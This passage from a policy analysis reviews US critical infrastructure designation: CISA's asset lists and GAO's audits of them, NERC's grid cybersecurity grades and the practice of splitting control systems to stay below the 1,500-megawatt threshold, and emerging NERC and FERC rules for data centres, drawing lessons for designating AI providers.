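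Critics suspected that the list was the reason New York and Washington had lost security grants while smaller cities gained. The department denied using it to allocate the money, according to Michigan Public (2006).

### A shorter list with few users

In 2007 Congress required a separate list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic for the nation or a region. CISA now runs this federal threshold list. To qualify, an asset must pass the thresholds for at least two of the four consequences that CISA considers. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 1,404 assets on the list in May 2021. Of these, 88 were in the top tier, which is for losses on the scale of Hurricane Katrina or the September 11 attacks.

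The shorter list left out entries such as petting zoos, but most states stopped contributing. Between 2017 and 2021, no more than 14 of the 56 states and territories sent updates in any year. Part of the reason was a lack of modelling expertise, but a council of state and local officials also told GAO in 2013 that the work took a huge number of hours away from more essential tasks. States nominated 421 assets between 2018 and May 2021, but the list grew by only 38. CISA turned down most of the nominations, often for technical reasons such as too little evidence on how long an evacuation would last.

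States that took part had a financial reason to nominate too many assets. The Federal Emergency Management Agency counts listed assets when it ranks states by risk for security grants. CISA officials said that states often nominated borderline cases, and reviewers found some nominated assets that no longer operated. The reward was small, because the list accounted for only about a tenth of the formula and legal minimums fixed much of the money, but the list was one of the few parts of the formula that a state could influence. If designation brought AI companies priority for power or government help, regulators should expect similar excess nominations.

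Only one of the six state agencies that GAO contacted used the list regularly, and none of the officials from the four sectors' lead agencies did. One CISA adviser had two weeks to check dozens of assets and called the estimates of consequences "a total guess".

Users also explained what the list missed. Before a major hurricane in 2017, water officials found that it didn't account for dependencies. It might include a major hospital but not the water system the hospital needed to operate. CISA officials pointed to large transformers. Losing one might not meet the list's thresholds, but an attacker who exploited the same flaw in many of them could cause national damage.

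GAO interviewed a small sample and warns that the answers don't represent every state or sector. CISA staff do use the list to find facilities in the path of an approaching hurricane. But a senior CISA official said the programme was no longer finding significant infrastructure that officials didn't already know about. If that was right, by 2021 the states' work was adding almost nothing to what officials knew.

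CISA's newer approach starts from 55 national critical functions. Most of the people GAO interviewed had not helped to develop it, had not heard of it or did not understand its goals. CISA replied that it had designed the functions for national analysis, so local operators were the least likely to know them.

### The list of companies

The 2013 list of companies where a cyber incident could be catastrophic is a closer parallel to designating AI developers. The Congressional Research Service describes the systemically important entities in NSM-22 as an extension of that list. In its 2022 audit, GAO mentioned the order behind the company list but evaluated only the asset list and the functions framework, so the audit provides no evidence on whether companies became more secure after the government listed them.

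The agencies in charge of the sectors also know little about their own results. Industrial Cyber's *DHS needs to work on strengthening critical infrastructure security efforts, GAO reveals* describes another GAO report from 2022, on a voluntary federal cybersecurity framework. GAO had recommended that lead agencies collect data on the improvements companies gained from adopting the framework, but by November 2021 none had fully done so. GAO concluded that until they did, how much better the 16 sectors were protecting themselves would remain "largely unknown".

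### How the grid standards grade computer systems

Electricity is a better test of designation because its rules are binding. NERC, the grid reliability body, writes cybersecurity standards, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and companies that break them can face fines. In 2013 FERC approved a method of grading computer systems by the harm their failure or misuse could do to the grid. Under the earlier rules, many power plants had virtually no duties, according to Power Magazine.

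| Grade | Typical systems | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| High | Control centres that coordinate a region or balance supply and demand over a large area | Full set, with the strictest requirements |
| Medium | Systems that could affect 1,500 megawatts or more at one plant; control centres that run that much generation | Full set |
| Low | Other systems that can affect the main grid, including those at most plants used to restart it after a blackout | A shorter set |

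The low grade for restart plants shows the limits of grading by size. These plants may produce little power, but the grid depends on them to recover from a blackout.

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2019), an audit of grid cybersecurity, traces the 1,500-megawatt threshold to an analysis by NERC's staff of the loss of a single large asset, which assumed that a neighbouring region could make up part of the missing power. Grid planners can ask for a smaller plant to be given a higher grade if it poses a particular risk. FERC doesn't keep track of which plants they have chosen, so nobody can easily check how often this safeguard catches plants that the threshold misses.

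### Splitting a control system to stay below the limit

Suppose one control system runs all four equal generating units at a 2,000-megawatt plant. That system is medium grade. If the owner replaces it with two separate systems, each running two units, each system can affect only 1,000 megawatts and both can be low grade.

Alrich (2015), a blogger on these standards, says a low grade appeals to owners because it means much less compliance work, mainly because they don't have to keep an inventory of low-grade systems. But a control centre that runs a plant above the threshold remains high grade even if the owner has split the systems inside the plant.

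NERC told GAO that it encourages owners to split their systems so that one flaw in shared hardware or software cannot take 1,500 megawatts offline. It says the separated systems are very diverse. GAO objected that an attacker might find a weakness they all share, and that each would have fewer required protections. Neither says how many owners have split their systems or how often the separated systems still share software.

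Suppose that each year attackers have a 2 percent chance of disabling a medium-grade system and a 4 percent chance of disabling a low-grade one (these figures are invented).

| Arrangement | Expected loss per year | Chance of losing the whole plant |
|---|---|---|
| One medium-grade system | 40 megawatts | 2% |
| Two low-grade systems with nothing in common | 80 megawatts | 0.16% |
| Two low-grade systems with the same flaw | 80 megawatts | 4% |

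Splitting doubles the expected loss whether or not the systems are really separate. It makes a total loss much less likely if they are, but twice as likely if one flaw disables both.

The regulator recommends this, so calling it evasion would be unfair. But under the rule, an owner who buys two copies of the same product gets the same lower grade as one who removes the shared weakness. A better rule would grant that grade only if the owner could show that the two systems don't share software, passwords or network links that would let one attack disable both. A rule for AI serving systems would need the same condition, because a provider could easily divide its service between two sites that run identical software.

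### Compliance and the low-grade systems

Inspectors do find violations. In January 2019, NERC fined an unnamed company $10 million for 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards, an average of just under $80,000 each. One large case can't show how common violations are. FERC carried out only eight audits of its own between 2016 and 2018, though each year it also observed eight led by NERC's regional bodies.

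Low-grade systems are harder to audit. *CIP low impact from the ground up*, guidance from ReliabilityFirst, one of those regional bodies, explains that an owner can protect everything at a site or only the low-grade systems. An owner who protects only the low-grade systems needs a list of them, because without one the auditors can't be reasonably sure that the protections cover them. The standards explicitly don't require this list, so an owner could have a clean record partly because the auditors had less to check.

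In 2019 GAO also found that FERC had approved the threshold without evaluating a coordinated attack on many smaller systems. FERC agreed to look into it, and the remedy took more than six years. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), issued in March, acknowledges that most systems are low grade and adds controls for the low-grade ones. Owners must verify the identity of remote users, protect login details in transit and detect malicious communications.

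The order keeps the 1,500-megawatt threshold and raises the minimum requirements for systems below it. This seems better than lowering the threshold, because an owner who splits a system to fall below it now gives up less protection and saves less work. One commenter, Tammer Haddad, objected that the standard requires owners to detect an intruder but not to respond. FERC answered that low-grade systems already need incident response plans, but it declined to add specific duties or deadlines for responding.

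GAO has marked its recommendation on the threshold as implemented because FERC acted on the problem, but this doesn't show that the grid can now withstand a coordinated attack. The standards also leave out most of the local networks that deliver power to homes and businesses. In 2021 GAO found that the federal government didn't understand well how much damage attacks on those networks could do.

A separate physical security standard for substations uses a test closer to an interdiction model. It covers substations whose loss in an attack could destabilize the grid or start a chain of failures. FERC approved a new version in September 2026, according to the Troutman Energy Report.

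### The standards reach data centres

NERC's standards have traditionally applied to companies that produce and carry electricity. They may soon cover large data centres too, because of events such as the sudden loss of demand in Virginia in 2024. NERC looked at about 33,300 megawatts of operating data centre demand and found that grid models couldn't predict how 77 percent of it would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*.

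In May 2026 NERC issued an alert at its highest level, but Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) notes that only companies already registered with NERC had to respond, which left the duty with grid companies. In July FERC gave NERC until 31 December to propose mandatory standards and registration rules for data centres and similar users, and until 1 March 2027 to plan further standards, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026).

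The duty to register might begin at 20 megawatts, according to Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors*. A company could then build several 19-megawatt sites without having to register. If the sites had the same backup settings, they could still disconnect from the grid at the same time, just as split control systems can fail together. Regulators could bring such sites under the rule by applying the threshold to the combined demand of sites that would react to a disturbance in the same way.

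The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, says the rules should reflect the technical limits of its members' equipment and not single out one industry. The argument about equipment matters because a data centre that stays connected through a disturbance to help the grid may put its own equipment at risk. The argument about singling out one industry is weak if data centres behave differently from other large users.

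PJM, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest and East, started a registry of large electricity users in October. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that FERC blocked PJM's plan to make big new users bring extra power or lose supply first in an emergency. FERC said states should decide who loses power first. Commissioner David Rosner thought data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers. A state can't identify those data centres from a registry based on electricity use.

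Rules for connecting to the grid also differ by region. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes proposals from six grid operators that differ on costs and on when large users must cut their power use. It advises developers to compare projects market by market, which could steer some of them towards regions with easier rules.

### Results that nobody has measured

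Auditors can check what a list covers, who uses it and whether companies comply, but they can't as easily count the attacks or outages that a rule prevented. In 2019 GAO reported no known case of a cyber incident causing a power outage in the United States. This does not show that the first grid cybersecurity standards, which had become enforceable ten years earlier, prevented any outages. If such an outage had a 10 percent chance each year, a decade without one would still occur about 35 percent of the time. Attackers may also have had other reasons not to try.

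Simulations could supply some of the missing evidence, but GAO found that the Department of Energy had assessed the risk with a model that covered only part of the grid, as it was around 1980. In March 2026 the department still had no date for a plan that would include a full assessment.

The audits described here don't report any of the following measures, although regulators could collect all of them.

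| Measure | How to collect it | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of serious outages that began at a listed node | Check each outage against the list as it stood the day before | Whether the list names the right nodes |
| Success rate of authorised break-ins | Test a random sample of systems in every grade | Whether stricter duties make intrusion harder |
| Weaknesses that split systems share | Compare their software, passwords and network links | Whether splitting removes a single point of failure |
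| Service lost and time to recover | Use the same definitions for listed and unlisted operators | Whether harm falls overall or appears elsewhere |

Testers would have to look for weaknesses without interrupting service, which is difficult at a working power plant and probably easier at an AI provider that can copy its systems into a test environment. The first measure could also mislead, because if the listed nodes became much safer, fewer outages would begin there and a successful list would appear to have named the wrong places. So regulators would also need to count the failures at listed nodes that backups contained before users noticed.
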